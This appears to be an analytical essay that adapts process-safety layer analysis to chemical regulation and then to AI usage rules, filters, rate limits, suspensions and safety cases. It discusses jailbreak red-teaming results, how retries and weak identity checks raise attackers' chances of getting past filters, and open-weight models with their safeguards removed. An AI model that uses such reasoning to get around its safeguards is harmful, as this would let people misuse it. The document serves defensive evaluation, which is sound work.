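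The agency has changed its approach more than once. For the first ten chemicals it evaluated after Congress strengthened the law in 2016, it assumed that workplaces had certain controls and that people followed them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. AIHA (2024), an association of industrial hygienists, reports that the agency stopped assuming in 2021 that workers always use protective equipment, and made this policy a formal rule in 2024.

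Refusing to assume that workers *always* wear equipment is different from assuming that they *never* do. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 20 parts per million (ppm) of a solvent, and a respirator lets through a tenth of it. If workers wear the respirator for a share w of the time, their average exposure is

20 × [(1 − w) + 0.1 × w]

This gives 2 ppm if they always wear it, 20 ppm if they never do, and 5.6 ppm if they wear it 80 percent of the time. As with the skipped gauge checks at the tank, a regulator needs to know both how often people comply and how well the measure works when they do.

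Industry argues that existing law already addresses this problem. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) quotes Mark Duvall, a lawyer for the main US chemical trade association, who was speaking about new chemicals when he defended "the reasonable assumption that employers will comply with applicable OSHA requirements". EDF (2019) replies that OSHA's limits allow much greater risks than TSCA does. UCSF PRHE (2025), a health research group at the University of California, adds that workers often lack adequate equipment.

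The solvent methylene chloride shows why EDF's point matters. OSHA allows an average of 25 ppm over eight hours. The EPA's 2024 rule set a limit of 2 ppm for the uses it still allowed. If the air in a workshop averaged 20 ppm, an employer could comply with OSHA's limit without issuing respirators, and workers would breathe ten times the EPA's limit.

The EPA's methylene chloride rule banned 40 of 53 uses. On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck it down in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court found the EPA lacked substantial evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment, and that the assumption conflicted with past practice and OSHA standards. The court also objected that the agency had judged the chemical as a whole instead of judging each use separately.

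Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the EPA has to base its decisions on substantial evidence and can't dismiss information in its records without strong justification. The court did not decide that workers wear their respirators, so an agency with survey data showing that they wear them 60 percent of the time could presumably use that figure.

The EPA had begun to retreat before the ruling. In May 2025 it told the court that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). In September 2025 it proposed to consider protective equipment in all its evaluations, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

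For methylene chloride, the bans and exposure limits in the 2024 rule no longer apply, and the matter is back with the EPA. The ruling did not strike down the general 2024 rule on how the agency evaluates chemicals. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* says this general rule still barred the agency from assuming the use of protective equipment in its butadiene evaluation, and expects a replacement rule in 2026.

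### A weedkiller label that farmers struggled to follow

In the dicamba case, the EPA assumed the opposite, that users would follow the instructions. Dicamba is a weedkiller that can drift or evaporate from a field and damage other plants. From 2017, farmers sprayed new versions of it over soybeans and cotton engineered to tolerate it. The spray killed weeds that had become resistant to glyphosate, the usual weedkiller, but also injured neighbours' crops, as Centner describes in a law review article.

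The EPA responded with longer and stricter labels. In June 2020, in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. EPA*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit struck down the agency's 2018 approval of dicamba. The court found that the EPA had relied on the label to limit drift but had ignored evidence that people were unlikely to follow it. Even conscientious users had found earlier labels "difficult if not impossible to follow", and the 2018 label was stricter still. The court also found that the EPA had refused to estimate how much damage dicamba had caused.

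Restrictions that are reasonable individually can be unworkable together. Suppose a herbicide label sets four conditions, for wind, rain, temperature and time of day, and any given day has a 60 percent chance of meeting each one. If the four are independent, all of them hold on about 13 percent of days, or five or six days in a six-week season. A farmer who needs ten days to spray every field must leave some weeds alive or break the rules. Adding a fifth condition would reduce spray drift from farmers who comply, but it would also leave farmers fewer days to spray and more reason to break the rules.

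Breaking the label's rules also mostly harms other people. A farmer who sprays on a windy day may damage only the field next door, unlike a worker who takes off a respirator and breathes the vapour. According to the summary of the 2020 ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the EPA also failed to consider that farmers might buy dicamba-tolerant seed just to protect their crops from their neighbours' spraying. Those farmers would have less damage to report, which would make the label look more effective than it was.

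The EPA approved dicamba again later in 2020. A federal court in Arizona overturned that approval in February 2024, mainly because the agency had not taken the public comments that the pesticide law requires.

On 6 February 2026 the agency approved three dicamba products, its fourth approval of such use since 2016, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Its finding of no unreasonable risk again depends on farmers applying the products "according to the new label instructions", as quoted in Western Livestock Journal's *Groups sue EPA over approval of dicamba* (2026). *OTT Dicamba Returns, Prompting Lawsuits* (Brown, 2026) reports that the new label halves the amount farmers may apply in a year and forbids spraying if a temperature of 95°F or higher is forecast for that day or the next.

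The National Family Farm Coalition (2026), one of the groups opposing the approval, objects that the EPA dropped the previous June cutoff for spraying and a 100-foot buffer for endangered species. Removing the cutoff gives farmers more days on which they can comply, but it also allows spraying in July and August, when heat makes dicamba more likely to evaporate.

EPA limited the approval to two growing seasons and promised to track the results. Farm and conservation groups challenged the decision in the Ninth Circuit two weeks after EPA announced it. In *Petition for Review* (2026), their lawyers Parent and Rankin say a central question is whether EPA complied with the court's 2020 ruling.

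Applying different laws, the Fifth Circuit rejected an unsupported assumption that workers never use protection, and the Ninth Circuit rejected an unsupported assumption that farmers would follow a label. LOPA analysts likewise ask for evidence behind a PFD.

### The suppliers' case

Suppliers have good reasons to object if regulators ignore every restriction. Many useful chemicals would harm people who handled them without precautions, so a regulator that assumes nobody takes any may ban a product that most customers use safely. Those customers might then switch to a product with a different hazard. For example, a workshop that replaces methylene chloride with acetone exchanges a toxic solvent that is hard to ignite for a highly flammable one.

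When a court overturns an approval, it also leaves farmers with fewer ways to kill resistant weeds. Legal Newsline's *EPA wrong to approve dicamba weedkillers, court rules* reports that Judge William Fletcher, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, said the court was aware of the practical effects.

Giving no credit can also discourage good stewardship. If the solvent company is treated the same whether it inspects 200 workshops or only prints a label, it has less reason to pay for the inspections.

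Still, the EPA accepted some restrictions. The methylene chloride rule allowed 13 uses under strict controls. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency has let several chemicals stay in use under workplace programmes that require employers to monitor exposure and to apply other feasible controls before relying on protective equipment. The agency ignored protective equipment when deciding whether a chemical needed regulating, then allowed for it when writing the rules. If it had counted equipment in the first step, it might have found no unreasonable risk by assuming that workers wear respirators, and so never have required the monitoring that would show whether they do.

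The assumption also made less difference to methylene chloride than the dispute suggests. In June 2020, before it changed its policy on protective equipment, the EPA had already found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). A less favourable assumption could have changed the finding only for the other six.

### When a restriction can earn credit

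A supplier that relies on a usage restriction, whether for a solvent or an AI model, needs customers who can follow it, a way to check whether they do, and the power to stop supplying those who don't.

The solvent company can check whether a customer is able to comply before it sells a drum. A workshop without extraction ventilation can't, even if it signs an agreement to do so. The company should also watch someone do a normal day's work under the restriction, because instructions can be hard to follow together even when each looks manageable separately, as those on dicamba's label might have.

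To check whether customers comply, the company could make unannounced visits. If it visited 59 randomly chosen workshops and found the ventilation running every time, the result would support a failure rate below 5 percent among its customers. But that could still understate the danger if the customers who break the rule use more solvent than the rest. For example, if 190 of the 200 workshops always comply and the other ten never do, only 5 percent of customers break the rule, but those ten might use 30 percent of the solvent. The company should therefore choose workshops in proportion to how much they buy, and include any that buy through distributors.

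Whether the company can stop a workshop's supply depends partly on its competitors. If another firm will deliver the same solvent the next day, cutting off the workshop protects the company's reputation but not the workers. Distributors can also weaken the sanction, unless their contracts require them to name their buyers and stop selling to a workshop when the company asks.

Even with all this, the supplier may discover misuse only after someone has died. If one use without ventilation can kill, the supplier would do better to sell the solvent only in drums that fit an enclosed machine, and accept losing customers who want to use it by hand.

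## Judging AI usage rules by the same tests

An AI developer that forbids customers to use its model for fraud or weapons work is in much the same position as the solvent company, because other people have to follow the rule, usually out of its sight. Usage rules are administrative controls. They are terms in a developer's policy, licence or contract that forbid or limit certain uses of a model, and many developers put them in an acceptable use policy. Most online services have such a policy, which *Acceptable Use* (Mitchell, 2020) describes as a list of things customers may not do "even if the software itself allows them".

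### What safety documents claim for usage rules

Developers may not give these rules much credit. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list acceptable use policies among the ways to reduce risk and call them common, but make no claim about how well they work. They also summarise the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which set out how each company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. The safeguards they list there include monitoring, filtering and restricted access, but not usage policies. The summary is brief, so the frameworks may contain more.

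Three months earlier, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had grouped safeguards into four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. None of its examples was a usage rule. Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, leaves "other concerns" to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The Usage Policy might still help against catastrophic misuse, but the framework doesn't present it as a main defence.

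The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. Developers who sign the code commit to safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives eight examples of mitigations, none of which is a usage rule. The list is open-ended, but a developer that added a usage rule would have to explain how it withstands someone who intends to break it.

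Elsewhere, the chapter says developers can collect information about breaches of usage rules and, if a model's risk is unacceptable, restrict its availability by "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions". But if the same people can still reach the same model, new terms restrict only those who obey them. The code also tells the developer to add mitigations and assess the risk again, so changing the terms isn't enough by itself.

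Usage rules have a clearer role in the code's copyright chapter, also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Developers commit to technical safeguards and to forbidding infringing uses in their policies, to reduce the risk that a model's output infringes copyright. If they release a model under a free and open-source licence, they only have to alert users that infringement is prohibited. Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain, explains that developers could not add a contractual ban on certain uses to such a licence.

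The AI Act requires model developers to keep documentation that covers their acceptable use policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. On the code's standard form, in a copy published by Dastra, developers can either link to the policy or "indicate that none exists", so they can complete the form without having one. Many people use a model through another company's product. The measures in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* require developers to share information with the companies that build these products, but don't require those companies to pass usage rules on to their own customers.

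Developers can also come to rely on usage rules in a safety argument without saying so. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its main safety framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now handle persuasion partly through usage restrictions, or leave it to regulators (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, OpenAI might now rely on a rule to control a risk that had called for tests and safeguards.

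None of these documents claims that a rule by itself stops someone who intends harm. A reviewer can check whether a safety argument relies on a rule by removing the rule and seeing whether the conclusion still follows, as with Company G's credit for training. The same check works for system cards, in which developers describe a model's testing and limitations. Suppose a card reports no tests of medical advice because the usage policy forbids medical use. Without the policy, the card gives no reason to think the model's medical advice is safe.

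### A policy with no enforcement

Suppose a developer publishes a policy that forbids using its model to plan an attack on a water supply but does nothing to enforce it. The scenario begins when someone decides to plan such an attack and asks the model for help.

The policy is specific, since it names this use. A policy that only told users to obey the law would fail even this test.

The usage policy isn't independent of the initiating event, because it works only if the user chooses to obey it, and the scenario starts with that same user choosing not to. By contrast, an operator who makes a mistake at the tank still wants the transfer to go well.

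The developer also has no evidence that the policy is dependable. To earn a credit of ten, it would have to stop nine in ten people who had decided to plan an attack. An auditor can confirm that the policy is on the website and that every customer ticked a box to accept it, but can't tell how often people break it, because nobody is counting the breaches.

The policy also fails the bow-tie test, because it doesn't detect, decide or act while the user plans the attack. It therefore earns no credit as a protection layer.

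A licence that forbids the same use of an open-weight model does no better. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model on their own computer. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall weights after release, and that users can more easily remove the model's safeguards. A workshop eventually runs out of solvent if the company stops supplying it, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely.

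The policy may still lower the frequency of the initiating event by discouraging some people from attempting misuse. It also gives the developer grounds to act later against a customer who breaks it. If the developer adds filters, identity checks or account bans, the policy resembles a degradation control, because staff can use it to decide what to enforce.

### Fewer attempts, but no fewer dangerous ones

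A fictional example shows why a large drop in attempts may not make people much safer. Suppose that, without a policy, users would make 10,000 attempts at forbidden uses a year. Of these, 9,900 are casual attempts by curious or careless people, and 100 are by people determined to cause serious harm. The policy deters 90 percent of the casual attempts and none of the determined ones.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
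|---|---|---|
| Casual attempts | 9,900 | 990 |
| Determined attempts | 100 | 100 |
| All attempts | 10,000 | 1,090 |

The policy cuts attempts about ninefold, which is close to the credit for a protection layer. But if only determined attempts can cause serious harm, the policy prevents none of that harm, and an analyst who divided the risk by nine would underestimate it ninefold.

The result depends on how dangerous the casual attempts are. If one determined attempt in 100 causes serious harm, and one casual attempt in 10,000 does, the policy lowers the expected number of serious harms from about 2 a year to 1.1. This is a real benefit, but less than a factor of two. Since the policy deters at most 90 percent of any group, it could reduce harm by close to a factor of ten only if nearly all the harm came from casual users.

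Some indirect evidence supports separating the two groups. Bengio and colleagues say that removing an open-weight model from hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find copies. However, removing a model is a stronger measure than forbidding a use, and they give no deterrence rates. The assumption that no determined user is ever deterred may also be too pessimistic. A company determined to use a model for illegal surveillance might still be deterred by the money it could lose in a lawsuit.

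Deterring casual users also makes determined attempts easier to find. In the example, determined attempts rise from 1 percent of the total to about 9 percent. If the developer's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen attempts, they would expect to find about nine determined ones instead of one.

The same change makes it wrong to multiply the policy's effect by that of a technical safeguard. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of casual attempts and half of determined ones. Without the policy, 149 of the 10,000 attempts get through, or about 1.5 percent. With the policy, 1,090 attempts remain and about 60 get through. Fifty of those are determined attempts, the same number as without the policy. An analyst who applied the 1.5 percent rate to the remaining attempts would expect only about 16 to get through. That estimate is too low because the policy removed mostly attempts that the filter would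 have stopped anyway.

### Where the comparison with process safety breaks down

LOPA starts from an initiating event with a known frequency, and assumes that safeguards fail more or less at random. These assumptions are reasonable for a control loop that sticks once in ten years. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that they don't suit systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In conventional risk analysis, total risk is the sum

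R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

where each f is the yearly frequency of one kind of harmful event and each c is its consequence. To calculate it, an analyst has to list the events and estimate every frequency. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for such new and complex systems, especially when an adversary can adapt.

The frequency of misuse is hard to estimate because the people most skilled at it are the least likely to be caught. A developer that collects reports of breaches, as the EU code suggests, counts only those it detected. If it detected 200 last year, the true number could be 250 or 20,000. A plant can miss failures too, as Buncefield's unlogged gauge faults show, but people who misuse AI can deliberately hide it.

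People who misuse a model can also try again. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests in 2025 found that sophisticated attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7 percent, since

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

In LOPA, a safeguard that fails on 6.7 percent of demands would earn a credit of ten. Yet someone who makes ten attempts has about a 50 percent chance of getting past it at least once. With thirty attempts, the chance rises to about 87 percent, and real attackers may do better because they learn from each failure. Repeated attempts weaken technical safeguards as well as rules, so analysts can't simply give either one the credits of ten to a thousand that LOPA gives to equipment.

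Bengio and colleagues describe open-weight models that people have modified to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, casual users can download it without knowing how to make one. The 100 determined users in the fictional example could therefore make some of the 9,900 casual users more dangerous, even though the example kept the two groups separate.

Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, so there would often be nothing to compare even a good estimate against. The EU code calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but allows a qualitative rating such as "moderate".

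The questions that LOPA analysts ask are more useful here than their numbers:

| From process safety | For deliberate misuse of AI |
|---|---|
| Ask what the safeguard detects and stops | Still works, and needs no frequency |
| Count each safeguard once | Still works: a policy and the staff who enforce it are one safeguard |
| Look for shared causes of failure | Still works, but one attacker may set out to defeat every layer |
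| Test the safeguard under realistic conditions | Still works if the testers can adapt and retry |
| Use a PFD of 0.1 or 0.01 from a list | Doesn't transfer |
| Multiply the layers' PFDs | Doesn't transfer, because the attempts that pass one layer are not typical |
| Claim a PFD below 0.05 after 59 successes in a row | Holds only for attempts like those in the test |

Gutfraind and Bier likewise recommend methods that don't need probabilities, such as layered defences, designs that fail safely, and structured reviews of what could go wrong. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields. In an earlier project to stop a chatbot from making things up, reviewers judged 15 percent of the strategies both highly promising and new to the project. That study didn't look at security against adversaries, so it is weak evidence that the strategies would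 stop deliberate misuse.

They expect numbers to become more useful as data accumulate. This seems likely for mistakes and casual breaches, whose rates may stay fairly steady from year to year. Data on determined attackers will probably go out of date faster, because they respond to the safeguards.

The lesson about evidence also applies to AI, where developers still fall short. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks. It found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

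### The case for usage rules

A usage rule can allow a question for one purpose and forbid it for another, even when a filter could not distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. A health official might need the answer to improve a plan, and an attacker might use it to get around one. A filter that blocked the question would stop both. A rule can forbid the attack and still let the official ask, but it depends on users being honest about their purpose.

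Rules also have legal force. A company with staff, assets and a reputation may abandon a project because its lawyers say the project would break the contract, while an anonymous user with a stolen payment card has much less to fear. The threat of legal action is therefore strongest against customers who have something to lose and whom the developer can identify. Some of these customers could do a great deal of harm.

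Mitchell notes that nearly every provider reserves the right to remove users "for any reason or none at all". A developer with such a clause can close an account even if its policy doesn't name the customer's use. Naming forbidden uses still gives customers fair warning and helps staff treat similar cases alike.

The best argument for usage rules is that many harmful uses are not deliberate. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 companies building products on a model plan to let it set drug doses without a clinician's approval. They don't know that the model sometimes confuses units. The developer adds a rule requiring a clinician to approve every dose, and explains why. If 45 of the 50 companies comply, the number of dangerous products falls from 50 to 5.

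This tenfold reduction differs from the ninefold fall in attempts because here the people who obey the rule are the ones who would have caused the harm. The rule lowers the frequency of the initiating event, as a good checklist does at a plant. It still isn't a protection layer, since it can't catch a wrong dose at any of the five remaining companies.

The developer could also check this reduction by asking a random sample of customers to show how their products handle doses. Most would have little reason to hide the answer. If the rule wasn't working, these checks might reveal why. For example, some companies might never have received the rule because they bought access to the model through another firm.

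## Deciding when automated enforcement makes an AI usage rule an engineered control

Developers can back a usage rule with software that blocks the forbidden use whether or not the user accepts the rule. Much of the published testing of such software concerns one rule, the ban on using a model to develop chemical or biological weapons. Someone who wants such a weapon will ignore the rule, so any credit must come from the software.

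### From the text to the mechanism

To turn this rule into a filter, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines allowed and prohibited content, uses it to generate example conversations, and trains a separate AI model, called a classifier, on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that checks each request, keeps checking while the model writes its answer, and cuts the answer off if it looks harmful. The filter detects, decides and acts without the user's consent, so it is an engineered control in the same sense as an automatic trip.

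A developer can add three other mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Does it detect, decide and act by itself? | Is it separate from the model's own refusals? | What to measure | What needs upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | Yes | Partly, since one disguised request may fool both | Harmful requests missed and harmless ones refused | Training on new attacks |
| Identity check for sensitive access | Yes, but it examines the person, not the request | Yes | False identities accepted | The list of approved people |
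| Rate limit | Yes, but it only counts requests | Yes | Attempts one person can make in total | Limits that suit current use |
| Automatic suspension | Only after something else raises a flag | Depends on what raises the flag | Attempts before suspension, and time until the person returns | The threshold for suspension |

Neither a rate limit nor suspension can detect a forbidden request, and if suspension relies on the filter's flags, a request that the filter misses won't trigger it. An analyst should therefore treat the filter, the limit and the suspension as parts of one layer, like the sensor, logic and valve of a trip. An identity check might earn separate credit if only people who pass it can reach the dangerous capability.

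### Measuring the filter

A filter's miss rate is informative only alongside its rate of false refusals, because a filter that refused everything would never miss a harmful request. Anthropic's first prototype, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), held up well over an estimated 4,720 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard so that its developer can fix it. But it would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

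The version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a month of real traffic flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Red-teamers tried to find a single method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one serious break, which took 30 hours to discover.

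The 30 hours is a better guide to how much protection the filter gives than the 198,000 attempts. Many of those attempts were steps towards finding a method, and someone who already has a working method can reuse it at once, so it would be a mistake to turn the result into a PFD of 1 in 198,000.

The new filter is probably better than earlier ones, but we can't tell by how much from one test with so few breaks. One older version had 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, but there would still be a 12 percent chance of at most one.

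Government testers also measure how much effort it takes to get past safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. Still, for every system it had tested, it had found a method of getting past the safeguards that worked across many kinds of malicious requests.

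The institute also found that safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. A developer that earns credit for its rule against biological weapons can't transfer that credit to its rule against attacking water supplies.

Safeguards also vary widely between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

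Breaks also differ in how much harm they allow. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by the capability an attacker gains, how broadly the method works and how easy it is to use. A developer could then distinguish a break that yields one vague answer from one that bypasses every restriction.

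### Why retries matter as much as the miss rate

If a filter misses a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against biological misuse. For two models released in November 2026, it was 2.9 percent (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 6.2 percent (Gemini 4 Neon). The table shows what these rates would mean if every attempt were independent:

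| Miss rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8% | 25% | 95% |
| 6.2% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 17% | 47% | 99.8% |

Cutting the number of attempts from 100 to 10 helps about as much as cutting the miss rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Either change lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds to roughly 10 percent, the level at which a protection layer earns a credit of ten.

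A rate limit alone only delays an attacker. At ten attempts a day, someone reaches 100 in ten days. Automatic suspension after three flagged attempts ends their attempts, and if the filter misses 1 percent, they have had about a 3 percent chance of success by then. But if the identity check is so weak that the same person can return 29 times, they get 90 attempts and about a 60 percent chance of success. So the credit for the filter depends heavily on the identity check.

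Strict suspension would penalise some harmless users. If 0.05 percent of requests are flagged and nearly all those flags are false, a user who sends 1,000 requests a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one flag and a 1.4 percent chance of three or more. Biologists would be flagged much more often, because their ordinary questions resemble forbidden ones. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that in late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3 percent of a set of benign or borderline biology questions. If each refusal counted as a flag, a three-flag rule would suspend many biologists on their first day.

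Real attempts aren't independent either. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in public red-teaming, and 2.8 percent of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If everyone had the same 2.8 percent chance each time, a person who sent 100 messages would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have sent few messages, but skill probably matters a lot too. If so, an average miss rate overstates the danger from a casual user and understates it from a skilled one.

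### A safety case that counts time

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest argument for an AI model is that it isn't capable of giving dangerous help. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to argue from its safeguards instead, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer.

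They don't give the safeguards a PFD. They estimate how much extra time the safeguards cost a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need.
2. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how long it takes.
3. A second team measures how much time an account ban costs, and the developer adds this to the first team's time for each ban it would have received.
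4. Experts estimate how many novices would make an attempt each year, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
5. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded model, subtracts the harm expected with no model at all, and compares the difference with a limit it has set.

Suppose an unguarded model would give novices a 10 percent chance of success after 30 days of work, and no chance before then. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, they need 90 days to reach the same chance. If 40 people a year would persist for 30 days but only 4 would persist for 90, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 4 a year to 0.4.

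That is a credit of ten, but only because 36 people gave up. If all 40 were willing to work for 90 days, the same safeguards would delay the harm without preventing any of it. The argument therefore depends on how persistent attackers are, which a developer can't learn by testing its filter.

Counting time avoids the problem with retries, because the red team's hours include its failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues describe how to test filters, identity checks and bans, but they report no results for any of them. For several important claims, the only evidence they list is "expert assessment", and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A reviewer of a real safety case would ask where each expert figure came from, as the British reviewers did with LOPAs for fuel sites.

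### Human review against the clock

Safeguards can fail suddenly after release, for instance when someone publishes a new method of attack. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer would fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In one simulation with example values, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after the safeguards collapsed. The rule for alarm responses, which allows at most half the time available, would give the developer six weeks, so a month is fast enough. If an attacker could cause the harm within days, a month would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases unsolved.

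The same test applies when staff review one user's conversations. If the user needs a month of help to cause harm, and staff reliably find and suspend the account within a week, the review could earn credit after timed drills, like any operator response. It earns no credit if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

Reviewers who see only the conversations the filter flags can't catch the ones it misses. To count as a separate layer, the review would need another trigger, such as random sampling or a slower analysis of each account's whole history.

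In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) says the company blocked the chats. These cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar ones went unnoticed. To claim credit, Anthropic would also have to show how much help each user had received before the block.

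### Whether the filter and the model fail together

Most models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, but how much protection this adds depends on whether the model and the filter fail on the same requests. Suppose the filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests and the model, on its own, answers 10 percent. If the failures are independent, 0.1 percent get through. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the model, 1 percent get through, and the model's refusals add no protection.

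Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested it with and without its filter, using a benchmark of requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. With the filter on, the system refused every request. With the filter off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), although earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request with the filter off.

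A test of the complete product would have given a perfect score both before and after the fix. But even the fixed version's score doesn't show that the two layers are independent, because a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may also get past the model. Testers would have to find requests that get past the filter and count how many of those the model refuses.

Putting two safeguards in separate software doesn't make their errors independent. Cunningham and colleagues compared two separate classifiers with a probe, a detector that uses little compute and reads the protected model's internal activity. The two classifiers' scores were more alike than a classifier's and the probe's, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They didn't compare any of these detectors with the model's own refusals.

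Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked more broadly for shared weaknesses by comparing seven approaches to AI safety, mostly training methods, against seven conditions that could defeat them. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions could defeat more than one approach. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover filters.

One of their conditions, that a developer may be unwilling to accept the downsides of safety, still applies to filters. Users who complain about refusals don't care whether the filter or the model refused them, so a developer under commercial pressure might loosen both at once.

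### When the credit lapses

A filter needs maintenance, as a trip does. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a publicly known attack on an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the newer model's built-in safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time.

Developers also adjust filters after release, so a test result can go out of date within days. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 improved between 29 October and 5 November 2026, with the share of benign or borderline questions it answered rising from 37.3 to 56.7 percent while it still refused about 99 percent of hazardous ones. Between early October and early November, the share of hazardous questions that Grok 4.7 didn't refuse rose from 11.5 to about 20 percent.

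If a customer may switch the filter off, it becomes an administrative control again for that customer, because it works only if the customer chooses to leave it on. SecureBio notes that developers can disable filters for trusted users, who may have good reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Suppose 5 percent of dangerous attempts come through accounts with the filter off, and the filter misses 1 percent of the rest. The overall failure rate is then about 6 percent, and a better filter can't bring it below 5. If 20 percent came through those accounts, the filter would lose its credit of ten. The developer would have to rely on how well it vets and monitors those customers.

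Once a developer releases a model's weights, automated enforcement earns no credit against anyone who downloads them. The UK AI Security Institute points out that these users can disable a separate filter, and that the developer can't patch a copy it doesn't host. A filter on the developer's own service still works there, but a determined user can run a downloaded copy instead. Clymer and colleagues' argument also fails for released weights, because one of its main claims is that the safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

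### What a developer would have to show

To claim a credit of ten for automated enforcement of a rule, a developer would need evidence on six points:

1. **Coverage.** The filter runs on every route to the model, and the developer has a separate argument for any account that is exempt.
2. **Miss rate.** Skilled testers devised new attacks against the filter as users meet it, with its false refusals at a level the developer will actually tolerate.
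3. **Retries.** The developer knows how many attempts one person can make across all accounts. If the answer is ten, the miss rate has to be about 1 percent or lower. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes 299 independent attempts without a break, and the result holds only for attackers no better than the testers.
4. **Overlap.** Before counting the model's refusals as a second layer, the developer has measured how often the model refuses requests that got past the filter.
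5. **Response time.** Drills show that staff can patch a new weakness or suspend an account well before the harm could happen.
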